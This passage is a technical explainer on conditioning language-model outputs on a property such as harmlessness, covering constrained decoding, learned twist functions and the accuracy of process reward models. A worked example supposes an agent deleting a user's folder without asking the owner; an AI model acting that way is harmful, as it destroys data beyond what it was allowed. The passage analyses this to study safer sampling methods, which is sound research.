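Constrained decoding is a less compute-intensive way to enforce a condition. It forbids any token that would immediately break the condition and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Developers commonly use it to make a model produce valid JSON (a structured data format) or database queries. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar work this way, as does the OpenAI API.

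In the four-answer example, such a filter blocks the harmful final tokens. Both openings can still end safely, so "Sure" keeps its probability of 0.80. Every answer is then safe, but 80% start with "Sure", whereas exact conditioning gives 51%. The KL divergence from the base model is 1.12 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.94.

The error comes from the rescaling. Let α_t be the base model's total probability on the tokens allowed at step t. Blocking gives a valid answer the probability

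p0(s_1:T) / (α_1 · α_2 · … · α_T),

while conditioning divides every valid answer by the same Z. After "Sure" only 25% of the probability is on allowed tokens, so blocking makes the safe "Sure" answer four times as likely as before. The safe "Sorry" answer becomes only 1.05 times as likely. Blocking therefore gives the largest boost to openings after which the base model usually goes wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the same path-dependent factor, and adds that forcing improbable tokens takes the model through text it would rarely have written by itself.

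Looking further ahead does not solve the problem if the check only tests whether a valid ending exists. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the case where that check is perfect. In the smallest version of the paper's example, the base model tosses a fair coin for each of two bits, and the answer must contain at least one zero. The valid strings 00, 01 and 10 should each have probability 1/3. The check allows either first bit but blocks a second 1 after a first, so 00 and 01 each have probability 1/4 and 10 has probability 1/2.

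The gap between blocking and exact conditioning can be much wider. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) constructs a model that opens with "b" 40% of the time and with "a" otherwise. It finishes validly 1% of the time after "b" and 10% of the time after "a". Blocking leaves "b" at 40%, while exact conditioning would lower it to about 6%. The paper also bounds the error at a single step by how much h varies among the allowed tokens. If they all have the same h, blocking and conditioning agree at that step.

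Blocking can still be useful. Each α_t is at most 1, so blocking can't lower the probability of any valid answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues on similar grounds that, when the reasoning is held fixed, constraining the final answer generally improves performance. This argument is good when only one answer is correct, but weaker for safety, where many answers are acceptable and conditioning is meant to preserve their relative probabilities.

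The usual filters can even fail to enforce the condition. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening brackets in a JSON object. The filter allows each bracket because the model could still close it, but the model may reach its length limit first. Their fix blocks any token after which no valid ending would fit in the remaining length. This guarantees validity but still ignores how likely the valid endings are.

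### Why nobody can compute h exactly

The obvious way to estimate h is to let the base model finish a partial answer many times and count the successes. With n completions, the typical relative error is √((1 − h)/(n · h)). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 160 completions when h is 0.39 and about 100,000 when h is 0.001. One would have to repeat this for every plausible next token at every step, and the prompts where the base model is most dangerous would need the most completions.

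Better algorithms cannot remove the difficulty in general. Botta and colleagues prove two results about the easier task of producing a single valid answer. Computing the exact h-function is at least as hard as this task, because an algorithm that had h could produce a valid answer by choosing a token with positive h at each step.

In the first result, the property is that a string of D bits contains an even number of ones. The base model picks the first D − 1 bits by fair coin tosses. It then picks a last bit that makes the count odd, except after one secret string, where it makes the count even. Nothing about the shorter strings reveals the secret, so any algorithm that can only query the model needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with D.

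The second result applies even when the base model is just a series of fair coin tosses. Suppose each toss determines whether to include an item of a given weight, and the property is that the included weights add up to a given total. Adding up the weights is enough to check a finished sequence, but finding a valid one means solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

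These are worst cases, and harmlessness in ordinary text may well be easier to predict than a sum of weights. Exact computation is possible when both the model and the property are simple enough. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, to imitate the language model. They can then compute the exact chance that the hidden Markov model's output will meet a formatting rule, but not the exact chance for the language model itself. For a property like harmlessness, the practical option is to learn an estimate of h from examples.

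### Agents, tools and other people

The derivation assumes that the model's tokens are the only source of randomness. This holds for a single answer, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. An agent that runs commands or talks to people also receives text it did not write, much of it unpredictable.

If the whole interaction is conditioned on a good outcome, the h-transform also changes the probabilities of replies from the tool or the user. A reply o that had probability P(o) gets probability P(o) · h(after o)/h(before o). The agent can adopt new probabilities for its own tokens, but the tool or the user will go on replying as before. Similarly, among gamblers who end up winning, everyone who bet their last coin won that toss, but this is no reason to bet a last coin, because the odds of the toss stay the same.

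Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The base model deletes an old folder immediately with probability 0.8 and asks the owner first with probability 0.2. Immediate deletion is harmless 25% of the time, because few such folders have a backup, and asking first is harmless 95% of the time. These are the same numbers as in the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, so conditioning on a harmless outcome makes the agent delete immediately with probability 0.51.

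With text, the next step would have removed the harmful endings, but here the agent doesn't control whether a backup exists. The real chance of a harmless outcome is 0.51 × 0.25 + 0.49 × 0.95 ≈ 0.59. An agent that follows the posterior therefore causes harm about 41% of the time, even though the posterior probability of harm is zero.

Graded rewards make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that conditioning in a random environment favours risky actions, because one very good outcome can dominate the average of exp(r/β) even when bad outcomes are far more likely. Suppose the right branch of Zhou and colleagues' tree now gives a reward of 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the conditioned agent still goes right 99.75% of the time, and the reward predicted there is close to 1. The actual average is 0.05, half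 the reward on the left branch. Changing the bad outcome from 0 to −100 lowers h on the right by less than 0.1%, so the agent would go right almost as often despite a 95% chance of disaster.

Conversations carry the same risk. Whether an answer about medicine doses leads to harm depends partly on what the reader does next. A model conditioned on the conversation ending well would underestimate how often readers react dangerously, and so could give a riskier answer. This conditioning does not affect the opening prompt, because σ takes it as given.

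*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, calls this error optimism bias. Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and look for the closest approximation to the posterior, in reverse KL divergence, that changes only the agent's choices. The soft Bellman recursion then stays the same at the model's own tokens, but uses a plain average wherever the environment moves:

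V(before the reply) = Σ P(o) · V(after reply o).

With a reward of 1 for a harmless outcome and 0 for a harmful one, V is 0.25 for immediate deletion and 0.95 for asking first. The agent multiplies its original probabilities by exp(V/β) and rescales. This tilting by expected safety, which was wrong for text, is correct here because the agent cannot control what follows its choice. At β = 0.2, the agent deletes immediately 11% of the time and causes harm 13% of the time. At β = 0.1, it deletes immediately 0.4% of the time and causes harm 5.3% of the time, close to the 5% minimum for any policy.

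The remedy works only if β is above zero. Under a strict yes-or-no condition, every policy in this example has infinite reverse KL divergence from the posterior, because the environment sometimes causes harm whatever the agent does. A developer could instead condition on something the agent controls, such as never deleting a folder without asking.

Another remedy changes the reward. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains a policy together with a model of the environment, and finds that the best environment model for its objective is optimistic. With the original reward, this model overestimates the policy's return. The paper corrects the reward so that the estimate becomes a lower bound on the true return.

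Current work on agents does not always separate the model's randomness from the environment's. Hwang and colleagues, whose method steers agents without changing their weights, note that tool responses may be random, but they treat the environment's responses as part of the base process and condition on everything together. They run several attempts in parallel, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. This is legitimate in a simulator, where dropping an attempt undoes its effects, but not on live systems, where an agent may already have deleted a folder and dropping the attempt won't restore it.

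## Learning to predict from a partial answer whether the property will hold

Computing the exact h-function is infeasible for a real language model, but a neural network can learn from examples to estimate it. This estimate, ψ_t(s_1:t), is called the twist function. It only has to be correct up to a constant factor at each position, because the softmax rescales the probabilities. In the four-answer example, the exact values after "Sure" and "Sorry" are 0.25 and 0.95, and doubling them to 0.5 and 1.9 would give the same next-token probabilities.

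### What the network computes

The network reads the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens. For every token in the vocabulary, it outputs log ψ_t of the partial answer with that token added. These values replace log h_t in the next-token rule. Zhao and colleagues start training with log ψ_t close to zero, so the first samples have almost the same distribution as the base model's.

The twist network can share most of its computation with the base model. Before its last layer, the base model turns the text into a vector of numbers, and a small additional network, called a head, can take that vector as input. Zhao and colleagues found that a head with a single linear layer adds almost no computation but is too limited to learn accurate twists. A three-layer head on a frozen base model generally worked well and still added little computation. A separate copy of the whole model roughly doubles the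 computation for each token, and it did not always do better.

The potential φ may come from a separate classifier, which would be too slow to call for each of 50,000 possible final tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore learn a twist for the last token too, and run the classifier only on the answers they sample.

Some networks output only one number, the value of the text so far. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) add an output head of this kind to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The head adds less than 5% overhead to running the base model. One number is enough to compare partial answers and discard the worst, but using it to choose the next token would require evaluating every candidate separately.

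### Regression on completed answers

The most direct way to train a twist is to let the base model finish many answers, check them, and predict the result from each partial answer. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, treats this as classification. Its loss is

−Σ_t E[ φ(s_1:T) · log ψ_t(s_1:t) + (1 − φ(s_1:T)) · log(1 − ψ_t(s_1:t)) ].

The loss is high when the network predicts a low probability for a partial answer whose completion had the property, or a high probability for one whose completion lacked it. The partial answers can come from any source, but the base model must write the endings, because they define h. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the loss gives h. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* uses the squared error Σ_t E[(φ − ψ_t)²] instead. Minimizing this also gives h, since the best constant prediction under squared error is the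 average.

Taking logarithms before averaging changes what the network learns. Zhao and colleagues point out that a 2023 method by Deng and Raffel minimises (log φ − log ψ_t)². At the minimum, log ψ_t equals the average of log φ, which for a reward is the expected reward divided by β. The network therefore learns the ordinary value function rather than the soft one, and tilts the language model's distribution by expected reward.

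One completed answer provides a training example at every position, but they all have the same label, which is only 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no property. Developers can get better labels by completing each partial answer several times. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Its training data contain 16 completions per step, K of which are correct, and the standard loss is the classification loss with K/16 as the label.

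These labels are still noisy. If a partial answer has a 5% chance of success, all 16 of its completions will fail 44% of the time. The noise averages out over many similar partial answers because the loss is linear in the label. But a large network trained on few examples can memorise the noise.

Li and colleagues have the network output both a success probability and a measure of confidence in it. These two outputs define a Beta distribution over the true success probability, and the main loss is the negative log-probability of the observed count K. This loss penalises a wrong prediction more heavily when the network is confident. The researchers used the trained networks to pick the best of 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with the standard loss, depending on the underlying model. Their selection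 rule also penalised uncertain steps, so the gain may not come entirely from better estimates of success.

### Soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning trains the network to satisfy the soft Bellman recursion between neighbouring tokens:

Let φ(s_1:T) be a positive score for how well a complete answer satisfies the property. The function ψ_t is trained to predict, from the first t tokens, the expected value of that score if the language model p0 writes the rest of the answer. The training loss is Σ_t<T E[ ( log Σ p0(s_t+1 | s_1:t) · ψ_t+1(s_1:t+1) − log ψ_t(s_1:t) )² ] + E[ ( log φ(s_1:T) − log ψ_T(s_1:T) )² ], where the inner sum runs over possible next tokens s_t+1. The first term trains each prediction to match the average prediction one token later, weighted by p0's next-token probabilities. The second trains the prediction for a complete answer to match its score φ.

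The first part of the loss penalises disagreement between the values at neighbouring tokens, and the second pushes the last value to match the real potential. During each update, the algorithm holds the later value fixed and moves only the earlier one towards it. The inner sum takes little compute because the network outputs a value for every next token at once.

The samples can come from any distribution that covers the relevant texts, since the recursion holds for every partial answer. If the loss is zero everywhere, ψ equals h. But only the second part of the loss contains information about the property. A network that outputs ψ = 1 for every text satisfies the recursion without predicting the property. Information from finished answers has to spread backwards through the recursion, and errors in later values carry over into the targets for earlier ones.

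A yes-or-no property also causes a numerical problem, because log 0 is minus infinity. One can replace zero with a tiny positive number, or use the version in *Controlled Decoding*, which omits the logarithms but barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Predicting 0 when h is 0.001 adds only a millionth to the squared error, even though a twist of zero removes the token.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) measures the quality of a twist by its Bellman error, which is how far the twist violates the recursion. It attributes errors in learned twists to networks that cannot represent the exact function, too few samples and incomplete optimisation. More data reduces only the error from too few samples.

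### SIXO and contrastive twist learning

One can also learn a twist by comparing samples from the posterior with samples from the base model. SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues published in 2022, trains a classifier to tell them apart at every length. The loss is

−Σ_t ( E_σ[ log( ψ_t/(1 + ψ_t) ) ] + E_p0[ log( 1/(1 + ψ_t) ) ] ).

Here ψ_t/(1 + ψ_t) is the predicted probability that a partial answer came from the posterior, when both sources are equally common. The best possible prediction is σ/(σ + p0), so the ideal twist is σ/p0, which equals h_t/Z. In the four-answer example, the ideal twist is 0.64 for "Sure" and 2.44 for "Sorry", in the same proportion as 0.25 and 0.95.

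The base-model samples are easy to get, but the posterior samples may not be. Rare properties also slow training, because the gradient from each posterior sample contains the factor 1/(1 + ψ_t), which shrinks as the ratio ψ_t grows. For a finished answer with the property, the ideal ratio is 1/Z, which is 1,000 if Z is 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning (CTL), compares two distributions over partial answers. One is the posterior's distribution over the first t tokens. The other, π_t, is the distribution that the current twist implies, proportional to p0 · ψ_t. The loss is the sum of forward KL divergences,

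Σ_t D_KL( σ(s_1:t) ‖ π_t(s_1:t) ).

The part of each term that depends on the network is

−E_σ[ log ψ_t ] + log Σ p0(s_1:t) · ψ_t(s_1:t).

Differentiating the second logarithm gives an average over π_t, so training changes the parameters in the direction

E_σ[ ∇ log ψ_t ] − E_π[ ∇ log ψ_t ].

The positive term raises the twist on samples from the posterior, and the negative term lowers it on samples from the current approximation. In the four-answer example, "Sure" has probability 0.51 under σ and 0.80 under π_1 when training starts. The gradient for its log-twist is therefore 0.51 − 0.80 = −0.29, and the gradient for "Sorry" is +0.29. Training stops once the two distributions match, which determines the ratio of the twists but not their absolute size.

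Zhao and colleagues chose the mode-covering forward KL divergence, hoping that early errors would be less likely to discard partial answers that could still end well. Because π_t has an unknown normalising constant, CTL requires drawing negative samples from another distribution and reweighting them, which adds noise. Using few positive samples is also risky, because training raises the twist on those examples and lowers it on equally good answers missing from the set.

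### When almost no example has the property

If Z is 0.001, a batch of 1,000 base-model answers contains one positive example on average, and 37% of batches contain none. A regression network can then reach a low loss by predicting failure for every partial answer. SIXO and CTL cannot calculate their positive terms without exact or approximate posterior samples.

For a model conditioned on harmlessness, positive examples are hard to find on prompts where the base model nearly always answers harmfully. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses CTL for the opposite case, finding rare harmful outputs. Those outputs are its positive examples, so they become harder to find as the model improves.

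Sometimes one can get an exact posterior sample by generating the answer first and then the condition. In Zhao and colleagues' infilling task, the model has to write 15 tokens that lead into ten given tokens. They let the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the given ending, which makes the first 15 an exact posterior sample for that ending. They trained one twist network that takes the ending as an additional input, so it can learn from every sample, whatever the ending.

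This works less well for a particular safety property, because the developer cannot choose the outcome. The developer can generate an answer and then randomly label it "harmless" or "harmful" using the classifier's probabilities. If only one answer in 1,000 is labeled "harmless", the other 999 are exact samples for the wrong condition, "harmful".

**Rejection sampling** also gives exact samples, but each one takes 1/Z tries on average. Zhao and colleagues needed several hours to collect 2,000 exact samples for one toxicity task, even with a 33-million-parameter model. The computation may still be worthwhile if the developer does it once during training and then uses the learned twist many times.

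A method that takes less compute samples answers using the partly trained twist and weights each one by p0 · φ/q, where q is the sampler's probability of producing it. The weights use the real potential, so an inaccurate twist does not change the target, but it can make the samples very unrepresentative. If no answer in the batch has the property, every weight is zero and the positive term provides no training signal. The twist is close to 1 at the start of training, so the first positive example has to come more or less from the base model.

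Zhao and colleagues nevertheless learned to predict a very rare property. They wanted ten-token story openings that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic, which could take hundreds of thousands of base-model samples to find. After 5,000 updates with batches of 1,000, CTL had learned a twist that sampled almost exactly from the posterior with orders of magnitude fewer samples. For their main comparison, they avoided the initial lack of signal by using the classifier's probability as the potential instead of a threshold. This also changes the target, because an answer with a score of 0.5 keeps half its weight.

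With a graded score, a developer can approach a rare property in stages. Suppose one answer in 100,000 meets the final threshold. The developer first trains a twist for a threshold that one answer in ten meets, then uses it to generate answers. One in ten of these may meet a stricter threshold, and those answers become the positive examples for the next twist. With accurate twists, five such stages reach the final threshold, and each needs about ten tries per positive example. Errors from one stage can carry over to the next unless the developer corrects them with weights. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also learns twists iteratively. In general, a trust region limits how far each round can move from the previous one.

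If the check returns only yes or no, staging helps only when someone can supply a separate measure of progress. *LatticeBridge* (2026) does this for structured text by measuring how far a partial answer is from meeting the requirements. It gives each token the factor exp(λ · reduction in distance). The product of these factors is the same for all finished answers at the same distance, so they do not favour one valid answer over another. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also allows hand-designed twists, such as ones that reward words typical of the desired grammatical construction. Harmlessness has no such obvious measure of distance, since an answer can be one word away from becoming dangerous.

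### How the objectives compare

Zhao and colleagues tested all four objectives on three small tasks. The first was to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with 20 tokens from TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The potential was the probability a classifier assigned to the text being toxic. The second task was to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review with 10 tokens from GPT-2 Medium. The third was the infilling task, again with TinyStories. The table gives the reverse and forward KL divergences in nats between each twist-guided sampler and the posterior, where lower is better.

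| Objective | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |

CTL did best on the two tasks with approximate positive samples. On infilling, where exact positives were available, SIXO did slightly better, probably because its negative samples are exact too. FUDGE had the highest reverse KL divergence on every task. It may have done poorly on infilling because the potential there is the probability of ten particular tokens, which is usually tiny. FUDGE's loss compares absolute probabilities, so differences between such small numbers barely affect it.

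Soft Q-learning's performance depended strongly on output length. In an easier infilling task with only two tokens to write, it had the lowest divergences of the four objectives, at 0.42 and 0.15. With 15 tokens, it did much worse than CTL and SIXO. Errors building up as information moves backwards through the sequence could explain this, though the longer task was also harder in other ways.

The ranking also depends on the amount of training. Zhao and colleagues compared exact and approximate positive samples using fewer samples in total. On toxicity, exact positives lowered CTL's reverse KL divergence from 2.99 to 2.54 and SIXO's from 2.70 to 2.37. SIXO was slightly ahead with both kinds of sample, although CTL was clearly ahead after the full training run. On the reviews, exact positives made almost no difference to CTL but lowered the divergence for soft Q-learning from 2.09 to 1.28.

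Exact posterior samples may be better used to train the sampler directly than to learn a twist for reweighting. Distributional policy gradient takes this direct approach and reached 13.27 and 4.90 on infilling, better than every twist objective. On toxic stories, it performed about as well as CTL.

A low KL divergence only shows that the sampler matches the property as the classifier scores it. When Zhao and colleagues used the tenth power of the toxicity probability as the potential, their method produced a story about a girl who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier gave this story a toxicity probability of about 88%, probably because of words such as "suck" and "hurt".

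More recent evidence supports contrastive training on larger models. Kim and colleagues compared it with squared-error regression in masked diffusion models, on toxic text, DNA sequences, proteins and the 8-billion-parameter language model LLaDA. With equal training time, the contrastive twists gave higher rewards for the same generation time on all four tasks, including on held-out reward models. They attribute this to regression's use of base-model samples, which include few of the high-reward samples that matter most during generation.

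However, a higher reward does not always mean a closer match to the posterior, because a sampler can overshoot its target. Part of the method's efficiency is also specific to diffusion. Kim and colleagues can turn one positive sample into many training examples by masking different tokens, whereas with a model that writes from left to right, one can only cut the answer off at different lengths. Their method also needs reasonably good positive samples, which are hard to obtain when rewards are sparse, and they leave yes-or-no rewards to future work.

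## When token-level estimates misjudge the whole answer

A sampler that uses a learned estimate in place of the exact h-function can deviate from the posterior in two ways. One is distortion, where the sampler produces only answers that have the property, but in the wrong proportions. The other is leakage, where it gives some probability to answers that lack the property.

In the four-answer example, the base model finishes safely 25% of the time after "Sure". Suppose the network estimates 50% and every other value is exact. "Sure" then has weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 against 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for "Sorry", and its share rises from 0.51 to 0.40/0.59 ≈ 0.68. Harmful endings still have a value of zero and are never produced, so the error only distorts the relative probabilities of the safe answers. Blocking bad tokens causes the same kind of distortion, because it treats every opening that can still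 end safely as equally likely to do so.

Now suppose the values after both openings are exact, but the network gives harmful endings 0.01 instead of 0. After "Sure", harmful endings get 0.0075/(0.25 + 0.0075) ≈ 2.9% of the probability, and about 1.5% of all answers are harmful. If the network makes both mistakes, 2.0% of all answers are harmful, because more answers start with "Sure", the riskier opening. Distortion can therefore add to leakage.

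A longer answer has more chances to become harmful. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the answer irreversibly harmful, the chance that this happens in a 2,000-token answer is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 200,000 per token. Real risk is less evenly spread, since a few tokens usually decide whether an answer is dangerous, but a per-token error rate that looks negligible may still be too high.

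An exact check of finished answers would stop leakage, because the developer could discard any answer that fails. It would not correct distortion, because the remaining answers would still appear in the wrong proportions. Developers have no exact check for harmlessness, only a classifier, which makes mistakes.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, found both failures in one task. They trained a small language model to write balanced brackets, then gave it openings unlike most of its training text. From one opening, it finished correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained value networks on 10,000 completions of that opening and used them to guide each token, which raised the success rate to 58% and left 42% leakage. In a further test on 12 openings, they applied the exact check at the last token and restarted failed attempts, so every answer was valid.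 The answers were still distorted, with the opening brackets further from their correct distribution on all 12 than with a sampler that could also delete tokens.

### Small errors that accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues also construct a case simple enough to solve exactly. The base model writes T letters, each an a, b or c with equal probability, and the property is that the answer contains no c. Each remaining letter avoids c with probability 2/3, so

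h_t = (2/3)^(T−t) if there is no c so far, and 0 otherwise.

Under the posterior, every letter is either an a or a b, with probability 1/2 each. Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a, and exact otherwise. The sampler still never writes a c, but it writes an a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

| Letters | Average number of a's, sampler | Posterior (mean ± standard deviation) | Total variation distance | D_KL(q ‖ σ), nats |
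|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 ± 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 ± 16 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 ± 50 | 0.98 | 11 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to T, while the random variation in their number grows only with √T, so the surplus becomes easier to detect as T increases. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at least of order ε√T until it approaches its maximum of 1. To keep it below 0.01 at 1,000 letters, ε would have to be about 0.0016.

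How much this matters depends on what the letters stand for. If a and b are two equally good phrasings, 52.4% instead of 50% makes no practical difference, and a distance of 0.55 exaggerates the problem. The error matters more if a slight preference at each token adds up to something a reader would notice, such as how cautious the whole answer is. At 10,000 letters, the sampler also makes each answer with at most 5,000 a's at least 85,000 times too rare, although these answers together have slightly more than half of the posterior's probability.

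Rohatgi and colleagues also show that if every estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, the total variation distance is at most T · √(2 · log κ) for an answer of T tokens. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and for κ = 1.1 the bound is already above 1 at three tokens, so it is uninformative for answers of ordinary length.

### An estimate that is one token late

An estimate can also fail because it reacts too late. In another example from the same paper, the base model writes T bits by tossing a fair coin. The reward is the fraction of ones and β = 1/T, so the potential is exp(number of ones). Under the posterior, each bit is a one with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. The exact value is

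h_t = ((1 + e)/2)^(T−t) · exp(number of ones so far).

Suppose the network outputs the right value for the text one token earlier, so that ψ_t(s_1:t) = h_t−1(s_1:t−1). This value doesn't depend on the latest bit, so it is the same for both candidates. The softmax cancels it, and the sampler still chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and the RLHF objective is 0.50 instead of 0.62, however long the answer is. Yet the estimate is always off by less than a factor of two, being 86% too high after a zero and 32% too low after a one.

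With a yes-or-no property, the same delay causes leakage. In the four-answer example, a late network assigns 0.39 to both openings and 0.25 to both the safe and harmful endings after "Sure". The sampler is then identical to the base model, and 61% of its answers are harmful.

Delays like this can come from training, because some values are much harder to learn than others. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this with bit strings divided into blocks of four or five. The base model tosses a coin for every bit in a block except the last, which it sets to 1 if the block has an odd number of ones so far and to 0 otherwise. An answer is valid if every block ends in 0. The last coin toss in each block determines the final bit, but to predict that bit a network must compute whether the number of ones is odd or even, which gradient descent learns slowly. One token later, the final bit is part of the input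 and the network no longer has to compute it.

The trained networks learned the values at the ends of blocks well before those at the deciding tokens. Until a network learns the latter, the sampler picks each block's deciding bit at random. With ten blocks, it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

The bracket experiment showed something similar, though its task is artificial. From one opening, the first fatal mistake most often came at token 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17, and the average estimate fell quickly over the following tokens. The network could detect many mistakes, but only after the sampler had made them, so it can help to let a sampler go back and delete tokens.

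### Estimates whose errors do not grow with length

In the example with three letters, the sampler's probability for a valid answer is

q(s_1:T) = σ(s_1:T) · 1.1^(number of a's) / 1.05^T.

Every a in the answer contributes its own factor of 1.1. The intermediate values do not cancel exactly at any token, because the faulty estimate lacks the averaging property of the h-function. After an a, the estimate is 1.1 times the true value, but the average estimate one token later is only 1.05 times the true value.

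An estimate is called consistent if it does have the averaging property. Its intermediate values then cancel exactly, and the sampler produces

q(s_1:T) = p0(s_1:T) · ψ_T(s_1:T) / ψ_0.

This is the exact posterior for the potential ψ_T. A consistent estimate is therefore the exact h-function of some potential, though perhaps not the intended one, φ. The only remaining error is the difference between ψ_T and φ. If the two are within a factor κ of each other on every answer, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the two posteriors by √(2 · log κ), regardless of answer length.

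For κ = 1.1 their bound on the distance is 0.44, which is rather loose. The ratio q/σ varies by at most a factor of κ² between answers, which alone limits the distance to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), or about 0.048. With an inconsistent estimate of the same accuracy, the distance reached 0.55 at 1,000 letters.

A fine-tuned language model provides a consistent estimate automatically. Take the ratio of its probability for a partial answer to the base model's,

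ψ_t(s_1:t) = q(s_1:t) / p0(s_1:t).

Averaging over the next token under the base model gives

Σ p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) · ψ_t(s_1:t) = ψ_t−1(s_1:t−1) · Σ q(s_t | s_1:t−1) = ψ_t−1(s_1:t−1).

When we average the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's over next tokens drawn from the base model, the base model's probabilities cancel, and the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities add up to one. For example, if fine-tuning lowers the probability that the first token is "Sure" from 0.8 to 0.6, the combined probability of all other tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The two ratios are 0.75 and 2, and their average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, the same as the ratio before the first token. The logarithm of the probability ratio, multiplied by β, is a soft value function up to a constant. Rohatgi and colleagues call this function implicit because nobody trains a network to output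 it.

A regression network computes the value of each partial answer separately, and nothing in its architecture forces neighbouring values to agree. With perfect training they would agree, since the exact h-function is consistent. Soft Q-learning penalises disagreement directly, but small disagreements that remain at every token can still add up. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that implicit value functions seemed to guide individual tokens better than explicitly trained ones.

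The result is weaker for fine-tuned models than it may seem. Sampling with the implicit estimate is the same as sampling from the fine-tuned model, so the difficulty lies in training that model well enough. The factor κ applies to the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. If every next-token probability in a 1,000-token answer were 0.1% too high, the answer's probability would be too high by a factor of 2.7. Consistency prevents errors from growing beyond κ, but κ itself may grow with the answer's length. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that implicit value functions may be harder to learn.

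Consistency does not prevent leakage either. Suppose a consistent network gives "Sure" the value 0.5 instead of 0.25. The values of the endings must then average 0.5, which they do if the safe ending has value 1 and the harmful one 1/3. Half of the answers that open with "Sure" are then harmful, and these make up about 34% of all answers. An ordinary softmax also never outputs an exact zero. So for a strict yes-or-no property, no finite κ covers the harmful answers, and the guarantee applies only to the proportions among the safe ones.

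### How accurate are trained estimates?

The best measurements come from process reward models. Many of these estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, which is the h-function when the property is correctness. If such a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the partial solutions it scores at 0.8 will lead to the right answer.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had six language models solve mathematics problems, then cut off each solution after every step. The model that wrote the solution completed each partial version several times, and the researchers compared the share of correct completions with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate within groups of similar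 predictions, weighted by group size. MATH500 is a standard set of competition problems, and the AIME problems are much harder.

| Model solving the problems | MATH500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Most of the error comes from scores that are too high. In Park and colleagues' results, these overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the mean squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

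Scores that are too high can lead a model to make too few attempts at a problem. Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to generate per problem, up to 64. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B almost always stopped after one attempt on MATH500 and got 23% right, compared with 48% when it always made 64. After they recalibrated the scores on 500 training problems, it made 64% of the maximum number of attempts and got 46% right.

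*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also finds that process reward models often overestimate the probability of success. Its recalibration method, which uses optimal transport, helps substantially when the original scores at least rank partial solutions reliably.

Calibration error is only a rough guide to how well an estimate would steer a sampler, because the sampler depends on the ratios between competing tokens' values. Multiplying every candidate token's value by the same factor can ruin calibration without affecting the sampler, while a network that gives every partial answer the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no guidance. Overestimation is harmful when it brings the ratios between tokens' values closer to 1. If two continuations succeed 2% and 20% of the time, conditioning should raise the second's probability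 tenfold relative to the first's. But if the network scores both at 0.7, the sampler leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

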